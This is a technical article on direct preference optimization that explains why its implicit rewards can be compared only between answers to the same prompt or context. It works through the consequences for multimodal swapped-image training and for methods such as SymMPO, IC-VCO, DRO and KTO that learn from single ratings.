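# When implicit rewards in direct preference optimization can be compared

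## How direct preference optimization compares two answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to give answers that better match people's preferences. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labeled. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO replaces the separate reward model with an implicit reward, a score that measures how much the language model's own probability for an answer has changed since the start of training.

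Developers adopted the method within months of its publication. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

Anyone who has the trained model and a copy of the original can compute the implicit reward of any answer to any prompt, but this reward is not a general measure of quality. The derivation of DPO drops a term that depends on the prompt, and dropping it is exact only when both answers are to the same prompt.

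### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A DPO dataset is a list of triplets (x, y_w, y_l), where x is a context, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected answer. The context is everything the model receives before it answers. It may be just the prompt, or it may also include an image or earlier turns of a conversation.

The way people collect these triplets naturally keeps the context fixed. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 openings of film reviews, sampled four continuations of each, and formed all six pairs per opening. For another, they used a public collection of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two alternative replies and a label for the one a person preferred. Newer datasets often replace the human judge or skip judging entirely. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and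 the rejected ones from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family.

To turn such labels into numbers, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which statisticians also use to rank sports teams and chess players. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

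P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. Only the gap matters. Rewards of 2 and 0 predict exactly the same choices as rewards of 102 and 100.

This is a rough assumption about people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process. We assume it holds in the algebra below.

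### The best policy under a KL penalty

RLHF fits a reward function to the pairs and then looks for a policy, meaning the language model under training, that earns high reward without straying far from a reference policy. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. For a given context x, the goal is to choose π so as to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π(y|x).

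The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers (all logarithms here are natural). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy to the reference. The penalty is useful because a learned reward is reliable only for answers similar to those it was learned from, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies.

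This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average, divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimize

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Now write r(x, y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(x, y)/β) and move it into the denominator of the fraction. The denominator is then π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is positive but does not add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own total fixes that. The total is the normalizing constant, which papers call the partition function:

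Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over every possible answer y.

With this division, and a compensating −log Z(x), the quantity to minimize is

KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x), where π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the choice of policy affects only the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the optimal policy is π_r. Its probabilities are those of the reference policy, each multiplied by an exponential in the reward and then rescaled so that they sum to one.

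Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers drawn from the reference policy, so it is larger for prompts on which that policy already produces high-reward answers. The quantity β log Z(x) lies between the reference policy's average reward on the prompt and the highest possible reward. It is also the best value the penalized objective can reach on that prompt. Computing Z(x) exactly would require summing over every string the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation, which is why the formula for π_r had rarely been used directly to train language models.

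### Where the constant cancels

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Two forward passes, one through each model, are enough to compute it, because a language model's log-probability for an answer is just the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens. The second term is the expensive one. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of rewards, and for two answers to the same x,

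r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − β log Z(x).

The two β log Z(x) terms are equal with opposite signs, so they cancel exactly, however large Z(x) is. The term also cancels in rankings of more than two answers, because every answer in the ranking carries the same constant. The original paper models these rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, a generalization of Bradley-Terry.

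The cancellation works because Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. If the two answers respond to different prompts, x₁ and x₂, the subtraction leaves β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂). This term can be positive or negative, and its size can't be determined from the two implicit rewards.

### The loss and its gradient

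With the constant gone, training is a matter of making the observed preferences as probable as possible. Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward of the current policy π_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. A larger margin means a smaller loss. At the start of training the policy and the reference are the same model, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero, and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.693.

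The gradient of the loss is the average of

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

Training moves against this gradient, so each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) scales the pair's contribution to the gradient. It starts at one half. It is about 0.88 for a pair that the implicit rewards order wrongly by 2, and about 0.05 for a pair that they order correctly by 3. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

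DPO works on pairs of answers that share the same context. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, its summaries beat the human-written references about 61 percent of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57 percent for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF usually used.

However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair. If both rewards fall by the same amount, the loss on that pair does not change, and the lost probability goes to other answers that may not be in the dataset. Lambert describes it as a core issue with DPO that the preferred and rejected answers can both become less probable during training, the rejected one by more.

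### Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). The function f can be anything. For example, it could add 10 to the reward for every answer to a cooking question and subtract 50 from the reward for every answer to a tax law question.

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because f(x) cancels in every difference between the rewards of two answers to x. They also have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both Z(x) and exp(r/β) for every answer to x by exp(f(x)/β), so the ratio that defines π_r stays the same. We therefore cannot distinguish equivalent rewards using the optimal policy or preference data, however much of that data we collect.

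Out of each class of equivalent rewards, DPO picks one member. Subtract β log Z(x) from any reward r and the result is the implicit reward of its optimal policy. For that member the normalizing constant is

Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ π_r(y|x) = 1.

When the constant is 1, its logarithm is zero, so nothing remains to compute. Only one member of the class has a constant of 1. If two members differed by f(x) and both had this constant, then exp(f(x)/β) would have to equal 1, so f(x) would be 0. The result requires a positive beta, a reference policy that gives every answer some probability, and a policy that can take any distribution over answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) stresses that real networks do not meet this last condition.

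This choice does no harm when the goal is to find the optimal policy, as it is in the paper. Any member of the class will do, and the one with Z(x) = 1 is by far the most convenient. Earlier RLHF work also often set the reward level by convention, shifting rewards to average zero on each prompt to keep training stable. A level chosen for convenience becomes a problem only when someone treats it as a fact about quality.

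In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that adding a shift that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing beta by c, and so changes the policy. How much better one answer is than another to the same prompt therefore affects the optimal policy, and under the Bradley-Terry assumption enough comparisons will reveal it. How good the answers to one prompt are compared with the answers to another stays undetermined. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the derivation to image generators, where the same holds with the text description of the image as the prompt.

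### Two prompts, worked through

A small example shows how badly the ordering can go wrong. Let beta be 1, and suppose each prompt has two possible answers, which the reference policy gives with equal probability. The answers to prompt A have rewards 2 and 0. The answers to prompt B have rewards 5 and 4, so both of B's answers are better than either of A's.

For A, Z is the average of exp(2) and exp(0), about 4.19, so log Z is about 1.434. For B, Z is the average of exp(5) and exp(4), about 101.5, so log Z is about 4.620. Subtracting log Z from each reward gives the implicit rewards.

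| Prompt | Reward | log Z | Implicit reward | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.434 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| A | 0 | 1.434 | −1.434 | 0.119 |
| B | 5 | 4.620 | 0.380 | 0.731 |
| B | 4 | 4.620 | −0.620 | 0.269 |

Within each prompt, the implicit rewards preserve the correct order and the gap between answers, which is still 2 for A and 1 for B. Across prompts, A's answer with a true reward of 2 now has a higher implicit reward than B's answer with a true reward of 5, by 0.566 to 0.380. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's answer has a 5 percent chance of winning that comparison with the true rewards, but a 55 percent chance with the implicit rewards. The difference between the two prompts' leftover terms, 1.434 − 4.620 = −3.186, accounts for the whole discrepancy. Adding it to the implicit gap of 0.186 gives the true gap of −3.

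The last column shows why. The optimal policy raised the probability of A's better answer from 50 to 88 percent and that of B's better answer from 50 to 73 percent, and the implicit reward measures only that change. B's answers were both good, so there was less to gain by favoring one of them. If both had earned a reward of 5, the policy would not have changed and both implicit rewards would be zero. An answer that starts at 50 percent can at most double its probability, so with beta at 1 its implicit reward cannot exceed log 2, about 0.693, however good the answer is.

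No analysis of the same preference data can make rewards comparable across prompts. If the rewards for prompt B's two answers were 1 and 0 instead of 5 and 4, people would choose between them in the same proportions and the trained model would be identical. Implicit rewards therefore rank only answers to the same prompt.

### What a shift by prompt does to a selection

This causes problems in practice when people pool answers to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones, for instance to build a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect for explicit reward models and for language models acting as judges, but not for DPO's implicit rewards. Their main test used 378 prompts, each with four answers that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers kept the 30 percent of answers with the highest scores and examined the annotators'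 ratings of those answers. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, and selected again.

The subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt, but it replaced between 23 and 50 percent of the selected answers and lowered the average rating of the selection for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. High accuracy within prompts did not prevent lower-rated selections either. In a separate experiment with small models trained for the study, the version that ignored each prompt's average rating ordered slightly more pairs correctly than the version that learned it (76.1 against 75.3 percent, at the larger of two sizes), but it selected answers rated 0.118 points lower.

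The subtraction in this test resembles the one built into DPO, since β log Z(x) is a kind of average of the rewards of the reference policy's answers. A similar loss is therefore plausible for implicit rewards, though the experiment does not establish it. Three of the six models were trained only on pairwise comparisons, and it is mildly surprising that their raw scores still held useful information about which prompts had good answers. The pairwise training objective does not fix the reward level for each prompt, but an explicit reward model can learn sensible levels by generalizing across prompts. An implicit reward lacks this freedom because the policy's probabilities must add up to one on every prompt.

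Comparing margins across prompts is safer than comparing rewards. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models, including the DPO-trained Tülu 2 13B. It added typing errors or a random web link to the prompt, or reworded the answers, and checked whether the model became less confident in the preferred answer. Each confidence comes from two answers to the same prompt, so any constant shared by their rewards cancels before the original and altered versions are compared.

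### Cases where the cancellation is in doubt

The restriction to one prompt comes from DPO rather than the Bradley-Terry model, because DPO replaces the reward with an expression that omits β log Z(x). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement that the two items share a prompt, and argues that comparisons across prompts can improve the data for an explicit reward model. Such a model outputs the whole reward, including its level, and can learn from a label that ranks an answer to prompt B above an answer to prompt A.

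Several kinds of data and several changes to the score put the cancellation in doubt:

- The two items may have different prompts, or the same question about different images, in which case each has its own constant.
- Unpaired feedback, such as a rating or a good/bad label on a single answer, offers no second constant to subtract. *GIFT* (2025) names this as the reason that standard DPO cannot use such data.
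- Two conversations may begin with the same message and then diverge, so that the later replies in each answer to a different history. Whether they still share a context depends on where one takes the context to end.
- Some variants of DPO adjust the score for length, for example by dividing it by the number of tokens in the answer, and the quantity they compare is then no longer the one in the derivation, even when the prompt is the same.

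## The case for keeping both items in one context

A strict reading of the derivation allows DPO to compare two answers only if the model receives exactly the same input before each. Researchers who work on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text, have defended this reading most explicitly. A popular way of training these models compares one answer under two different images.

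### Why developers swap the image

Vision-language models often answer from the prompt and neglect the image. In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured one such model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on captions from 1,000 examples with contrasting images. Perplexity was lowest with no image and highest with the image that matched the caption.

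Ordinary DPO does little to correct this. Both answers come with the same image, and differences in wording are often enough to tell them apart. Many developers have therefore added a second loss, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, introduced. It keeps the answer y fixed and compares an image m that fits it with an image m′ that fits it less well, such as a cropped copy:

−log σ(β log[π_θ(y|m, x)/π_ref(y|m, x)] − β log[π_θ(y|m′, x)/π_ref(y|m′, x)]).

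This is the DPO loss with two images in place of two answers. It falls when training raises the probability of y more under m than under m′.

Variants are common. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) pairs original images with distorted ones. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, explain that the normalizing constant cancels because it depends only on the input, but then swap the image, which is part of the input, without correcting for the change. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, write the constant as a function of both prompt and image but leave it out when comparing two images. The method of Wu and colleagues makes four comparisons, all across contexts. It compares a matching image with no image, then no image with a contradictory one, and repeats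 both steps with the images' roles reversed.

### The term that remains

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, objected that this loss does not follow from DPO's derivation. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, make the same objection. The reward is still the implicit reward plus β log Z, but Z now depends on the image as well as the prompt. Changing the image changes both the reference policy's probabilities and the rewards, so Z(m, x) and Z(m′, x) generally differ. Subtracting the reward of y under m′ from its reward under m gives

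r(m, x, y) − r(m′, x, y) = u + c,

where u is the difference between the two implicit rewards and

c = β log Z(m, x) − β log Z(m′, x) = β log[Z(m, x)/Z(m′, x)].

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is therefore −log σ(u + c). The swapped-image loss is −log σ(u), which amounts to assuming that c is zero for every pair.

β log Z is the highest value the penalized objective can reach in a context, so c measures how much better the best policy could do with m than with m′. If m is a clear photograph and m′ is a crop that hides the subject of the question, c is probably positive. Liu and colleagues interpret c as the difference in the overall quality of the reference model's answers with the two images.

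The leftover term c changes how much weight each pair gets in the gradient. The weight is σ(−(u + c)) with the term and σ(−u) without it. At the start of training u is zero, so the swapped-image loss, which omits c, gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The weight should be 0.12 if c is 2, and 0.88 if c is −2. Liu and colleagues infer that models trained without the term pay too much attention to uninformative images and reason too little about complex ones. The algebra establishes only that the weights are wrong, and it would take experiments to determine how that affects a model's use of images.

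Deng and colleagues call the leftover term an "uncontrollable offset". Two items are equally good when u + c = 0, so the boundary between winning and losing is at u = −c, but the loss places it at u = 0. Developers can't correct this by tuning a single constant and adding it to the loss, because c depends on both images and the prompt. Calculating c for each pair is also hard, because it requires the two normalizing constants that DPO is designed to avoid.

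The two papers disagree about whether c changes during training. Liu and colleagues treat it as a constant, which is right if a single fixed reward produced all the labels. Deng and colleagues say it depends on the policy. Strictly, the policy alone cannot determine c, because equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy but can have different values of c.

### When the offset changes the answer

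Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and a cropped copy shows half of the dog and no ball. The reference policy gives each of the two possible answers, "a dog" and "a ball", a probability of 50 percent under either image. Let beta be 1. For the full photograph, both answers have a reward of 3. For the crop, "a dog" has a reward of 1 and "a ball" has a reward of −1.

"A dog" suits the full photograph better than the crop, with a true reward of 3 compared with 1. But the optimal policy leaves its probability at 50 percent for the photograph, because the other answer is just as good, and raises it to 88 percent for the crop. The implicit rewards are therefore 0 for the photograph and 0.566 for the crop, so u is −0.566. Adding the leftover term of 2.566 gives the true difference of 2. If people compared the two items many times and chose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the corrected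 loss would be lowest at u = −0.566, the value the optimal policy gives. The uncorrected loss would be lowest at u = 2, which requires a different policy.

This is the best argument for the strict view, but it applies less directly to how developers build these datasets. They usually damage or replace an image and always label the original as the winner, instead of asking people to compare images. Because the labels all point the same way, both losses keep raising u, and c affects only how strongly each pair raises it. The objection is then more about the relative weight of training examples than the direction of training.

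### SymMPO: two images, two answers under each

Liu and colleagues propose Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization (SymMPO) as a repair. It starts with an image m, a prompt x and a correct answer y. It then selects the most similar other image in the dataset, m′, using CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors that are closer together when the images have similar content. Finally, it adds y′, a correct answer to the same prompt about m′. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how the people in a picture know each other. The original image shows two men and a woman sharing a meal, and the similar image shows two men, a woman and a child at a table.

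Each answer is right for one image and at least partly wrong for the other. SymMPO compares the two answers under m, where y should win, and again under m′, where y′ should win. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the loss is

−log σ(r̂(m, x, y) − r̂(m, x, y′)) − log σ(r̂(m′, x, y′) − r̂(m′, x, y)).

Both rewards in the first term belong to the context (m, x), so Z(m, x) cancels. Z(m′, x) cancels in the second term for the same reason. The difference between the two constants has no effect because no comparison contains both.

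Liu and colleagues also argue that a swapped-image pair contains only one answer, so it gives the model no example of a mistake to avoid for a given image. In SymMPO, the rejected answer is a plausible description of a similar scene, and the model has to use the image to reject it.

SymMPO also has a margin-consistency loss, (Δ − Δ′)², where Δ is the margin of y over y′ under m and Δ′ is the margin of y′ over y under m′, both without the factor beta. For example, margins of 3 and 1 give a penalty of 4. The paper's reason for this loss is that the images are nearly identical, so the preferences should be about equally strong. The Bradley-Terry model does not imply this, since y may be badly wrong for m′ while y′ is only slightly wrong for m.

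Rearranging the terms suggests a better reason for the loss. Δ − Δ′ equals the sum of y's log-ratios under the two images minus the same sum for y′. It is zero when training has favored neither answer overall. The loss therefore discourages the model from preferring one answer regardless of the image, a preference these methods are meant to prevent. The constants cancel because each margin compares answers within one context. In the paper's experiments, this loss had a weight of 0.0001, compared with 0.5 for the pair loss.

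An anchor loss, which SymMPO takes over from earlier work, deals with DPO's tendency to let the probabilities of both answers fall. For each correct answer it adds

−log σ(r̂ − δ),

where δ is a threshold that the researchers set to zero. The loss is smaller when the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference policy.

The anchor loss does not meet SymMPO's own standard, at least if we read it as a statement about rewards. It compares one implicit reward with a fixed number, so Z(m, x) does not cancel. The loss is easier to defend as a direct restraint on probabilities than as a claim about how good the answer is. SymMPO's full objective adds these three losses to ordinary DPO on a preferred and a rejected answer to the original image.

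### IC-VCO: both images in one context

Deng and colleagues' method, In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), gives the model both images at once to keep the direct contrast between them that SymMPO gives up. The context is the sequence M = [m, m′] followed by the prompt and an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". When the instruction refers to m, y is the preferred answer and y′ the rejected one, and the preference is reversed when it refers to m′. The order of the images is random, so the model cannot learn to favor a position.

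If x̂ is the prompt with the instruction that points to m, both answers in the first comparison have the context (M, x̂), so Z(M, x̂) cancels. Because the instruction is part of the context, comparing y under one instruction with y under the other would again leave a term that doesn't cancel, even though the images and the question are the same.

People normally give these models one image at a time, so skill at comparing two images might not carry over. To address this, IC-VCO also trains on each image alone with ordinary DPO, comparing y with y′ under m and y′ with y under m′, much as SymMPO does. In the experiments, this single-image loss had a weight of 1.75, against 0.75 for the two-image loss.

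The second measure is a form of distillation, in which one set of predictions serves as the training target for another. The logistic function turns the margin in the two-image context into a probability, p_multi, that the correct answer wins. The margin with one image gives a second probability, p_single. The distillation loss is

−[p_multi · log p_single + (1 − p_multi) · log(1 − p_single)],

which is smallest when the two probabilities agree. It applies only if p_multi is above 0.5, so that the target favors the correct answer, and only if p_single is below p_multi. If p_multi is 0.8 and p_single is 0.6, training raises p_single. If p_single is already 0.9, the loss is switched off, since it would otherwise lower a prediction that was better than its target. The researchers also block the gradient through p_multi, so this loss cannot reach agreement by making the two-image predictions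 worse.

Distillation connects two different contexts without leaving an uncancelled term, because it compares probabilities computed from complete margins. But it assumes that an answer's advantage should be the same with or without a second image, which is reasonable when the instruction makes that image irrelevant to the answer.

### Edited images

Even with a shared context, the model may not learn to look at details. If m′ comes from an image generator, its lighting, style and background may differ from those of m, and the model can use these differences to decide which answer belongs to which image. Deng and colleagues therefore make m′ by editing m in one place.

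They start from the roughly 21,400 examples in SymMPO's dataset. A vision-language model reads each image with its correct and rejected answers and plans an edit to the image. If the rejected answer contains a specific false detail, the edit makes that detail true. Otherwise, the edit contradicts something in the correct answer. The same model then changes only the words in the correct answer that no longer fit, and an image editor makes the edit. Finally, the vision-language model checks the result, corrects small errors in the text, and discards failed edits.

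This produced 19,453 examples. More than half change an attribute of an object, most of the others add or remove something, and only 828 change a relation between objects. The edited images had an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 to their originals, compared with 72.9 for the generated images in the earlier dataset.

The two answers differ in only a few words, so the researchers can restrict the single-image comparison to the tokens that describe the edit. This focuses training on the relevant detail, but the derivation covers the implicit reward of a whole answer, not a sum over selected tokens.

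### What the repairs cost

SymMPO needs a correct answer for every additional image, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Their pipeline captions each image with a 32-billion-parameter model and samples several answers from the reference model. A large language model sorts the claims in those answers by whether they agree with the caption, and the pipeline then rewrites the claims into good and bad answers. The captions tend to cover objects and the general scene, so errors about finer details can end up in the training data. SymMPO also needs a second image with content to describe. A swapped-image loss can use a completely black image, but SymMPO would have no informative answer to learn from.

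IC-VCO also has the extra answers, uses longer inputs and depends on outside models for planning, editing and checking. One edit takes about 14 seconds on an Nvidia H20 GPU, and editing the whole starting dataset takes a little over 80 hours. Before preference training, the researchers also had to fine-tune the model on two-image examples so it would follow the new instruction.

Some gap between training and use also remains. Late in training, the two-image comparison favored the correct answer 8.4 percentage points more often when the target image came second, even though the order was random. The difference was only 0.6 points in the single-image comparison, which matches how people use the model, so little of this bias carried over to use.

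Keeping the image fixed also has a drawback. If the question alone makes one answer more likely, the model can lower an ordinary DPO loss by learning that tendency. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* that holding the answer fixed and changing the image cancels whatever the question alone implies about that answer. They note that in SymMPO this cancellation happens only when the two comparisons are taken together.

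A single comparison can include both cancellations. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) give the model an image with a helpful caption and calculate the margin between a correct and an incorrect answer. They then recalculate the margin without the caption and train the model to make the first margin larger than the second. Each margin compares answers within one context, so its normalizing constant cancels. Comparing the two margins also cancels any advantage that an answer has in both contexts. The method uses the same two answers each time, so it needs no new ones.

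The method needs an assumption beyond the Bradley-Terry model, that a preference should grow stronger when the context contains more relevant information. The model could also widen the gap between the two contexts by getting worse without the caption, so Ko and colleagues add an ordinary DPO loss for each context.

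## The case for supplying the missing constant

Most chatbot feedback rates a single answer to a prompt, as when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than comparing two answers. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that such ratings are far more abundant than preference pairs, which companies usually pay raters to produce. They also expect pairs to become harder to label, because choosing between two answers takes more effort when both are good. A strict rule against comparisons across contexts would leave all the single-answer ratings unused.

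Reducing scores to pairs can also discard information. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that both answers in a pair may be better than anything the model currently writes, yet DPO pushes their probabilities in opposite directions. DPO treats a program that passes 90 percent of its tests as the bad example if the other program in the pair passes 95 percent.

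Training on single answers requires a way to deal with β log Z(x). Some researchers compare answers to different prompts directly or regularize the constant toward 1. The methods below learn the constant, approximate it, or change the reward so that its value is known.

### Why one rating is not enough

Suppose that a rating gives the reward r(x, y) directly. The derivation of DPO then gives

r(x, y) − β log Z(x) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

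Without a second answer to the same prompt, there is no second equation to subtract, so nothing cancels β log Z(x).

Ignoring the constant gives the policy targets it cannot meet. In the earlier example, prompt B had two answers with rewards of 5 and 4, each with a reference probability of 50 percent, and beta was 1. Fitting the implicit rewards to 5 and 4 would mean multiplying the two probabilities by about 148 and 55, so that they added up to 101.5, which is Z, instead of 1. Subtracting log Z, or 4.620, from each reward changes the targets to 0.380 and −0.620, which the policy can meet exactly. Training then lowers the probability of the second answer instead of raising it.

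Good/bad labels have the same problem. Suppose people call an answer good if its reward is above 3. The corresponding cutoff for the implicit reward is 3 − log Z(x), which is 1.566 for prompt A and −1.620 for prompt B. A method that uses one cutoff for every prompt will misclassify some answers, whatever that cutoff is.

### DRO learns the constant with a second network

Richemond and colleagues' method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second neural network to predict β log Z(x) from the prompt. They call this prediction the value function, V(x), and train both networks to minimize the average of

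½ · [r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]².

The policy and the value function can each be adjusted freely, so it may seem that V(x) could settle on the wrong number. Richemond and colleagues prove that it cannot if the data cover every answer the reference policy could give. When the loss is zero for all of these answers,

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / exp(V(x)/β).

The probabilities on the left add up to one, so exp(V(x)/β) must equal Z(x). Nobody has to sum over all possible strings, because the policy is already normalized.

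Real datasets contain only a few answers to each prompt, and with a single answer the argument fails. If V(x) equals that answer's reward, the loss on the example is zero with the policy unchanged, so the policy learns nothing from the rating. DRO therefore relies on the value network to learn from similar prompts what reward to expect. Errors in V lead to errors in the policy's log-probabilities, and Richemond and colleagues derive a limit on these that is proportional to the error in V divided by beta.

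V(x) looks like the baseline that reinforcement learning programs often subtract from the reward to reduce noise. When answers come from the current policy, any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged. DRO trains on a fixed set of answers from other sources, so a wrong V(x) does change the average gradient.

The main experiment used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. Richemond and colleagues trained T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, then had Google's PaLM 2 compare their answers on five sets of 1,000 test prompts. DRO beat KTO, a method for good/bad labels, in 63.4 percent of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5 percent with the larger one. DRO had some advantage because it trained on the scores themselves, while KTO received only a label for whether each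 score was above the average of its batch.

A smaller test compared a correction with one value for a whole batch to one whose value could vary. The model beat its starting point 72.1 percent of the time with the single value and 76.6 percent with the varying one. This supports a correction that varies by prompt, but not conclusively, since the paper also describes the varying version as having one value per token. DRO's correction does vary by prompt, but it requires training another network. Using one network for both the model and the correction cut the win rate to below 58 percent.

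### KTO subtracts a reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from a theory of human judgment. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With z₀ as the reference point and the default weights, the loss is

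- 1 − σ(r̂(x, y) − βz₀) for an answer labeled good, and
- 1 − σ(βz₀ − r̂(x, y)) for an answer labeled bad.

In the theory behind the method, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy on prompt x. Although Ethayarajh and colleagues did not design it to handle the normalizing constant, this choice would remove it. It makes βz₀ the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers. For the optimal policy,

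r̂(x, y) − βz₀ = [r(x, y) − β log Z(x)] − [E r(x, y′) − β log Z(x)] = r(x, y) − E r(x, y′),

where y′ is an answer that the policy gives to the same prompt. The policy's average answer serves as the missing partner.

Calculating this average for each prompt would be slow because it would require sampling new answers throughout training. KTO instead approximates it from a small batch of examples, pairing each prompt with the next example's answer and the last prompt with the first answer. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result as z₀ for every example in the batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correctly matched answers because people often selected them for being very good or very bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large.

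The shortcut breaks the cancellation because the reference point is now one number for the whole batch, while β log Z(x) differs from prompt to prompt. The number is also estimated from answers to other questions. We learn little about the usual quality of cooking answers from how much training has changed the probability of giving tax advice in reply to a cooking question. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. Richemond and colleagues describe KTO as assuming that Z is the same for every prompt in a batch.

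#### Equivalent rewards with different human values

Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and preference pairs cannot distinguish them. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards can still imply different human values, where the value of an answer is σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀)).

For example, let beta be 1 and z₀ be 0. Answers with rewards of 2 and 0 have values of 0.88 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both rewards changes the values to 0.99 and 0.95. Someone comparing the two answers would choose just as before, but would now be pleased with either.

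The theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards shift. If z₀ also rose by 3, the values would not change. The result therefore applies only when people judge answers by a fixed standard, not against other answers to the same prompt. It shows that single ratings can contain information that pairs lack, but not that KTO's batch estimate recovers it.

#### What KTO's experiments test

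Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass through UltraFeedback. They split each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. In a further run they kept only one answer per prompt, which halved the data, and in another they removed the reference point.

| Training method | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
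| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |

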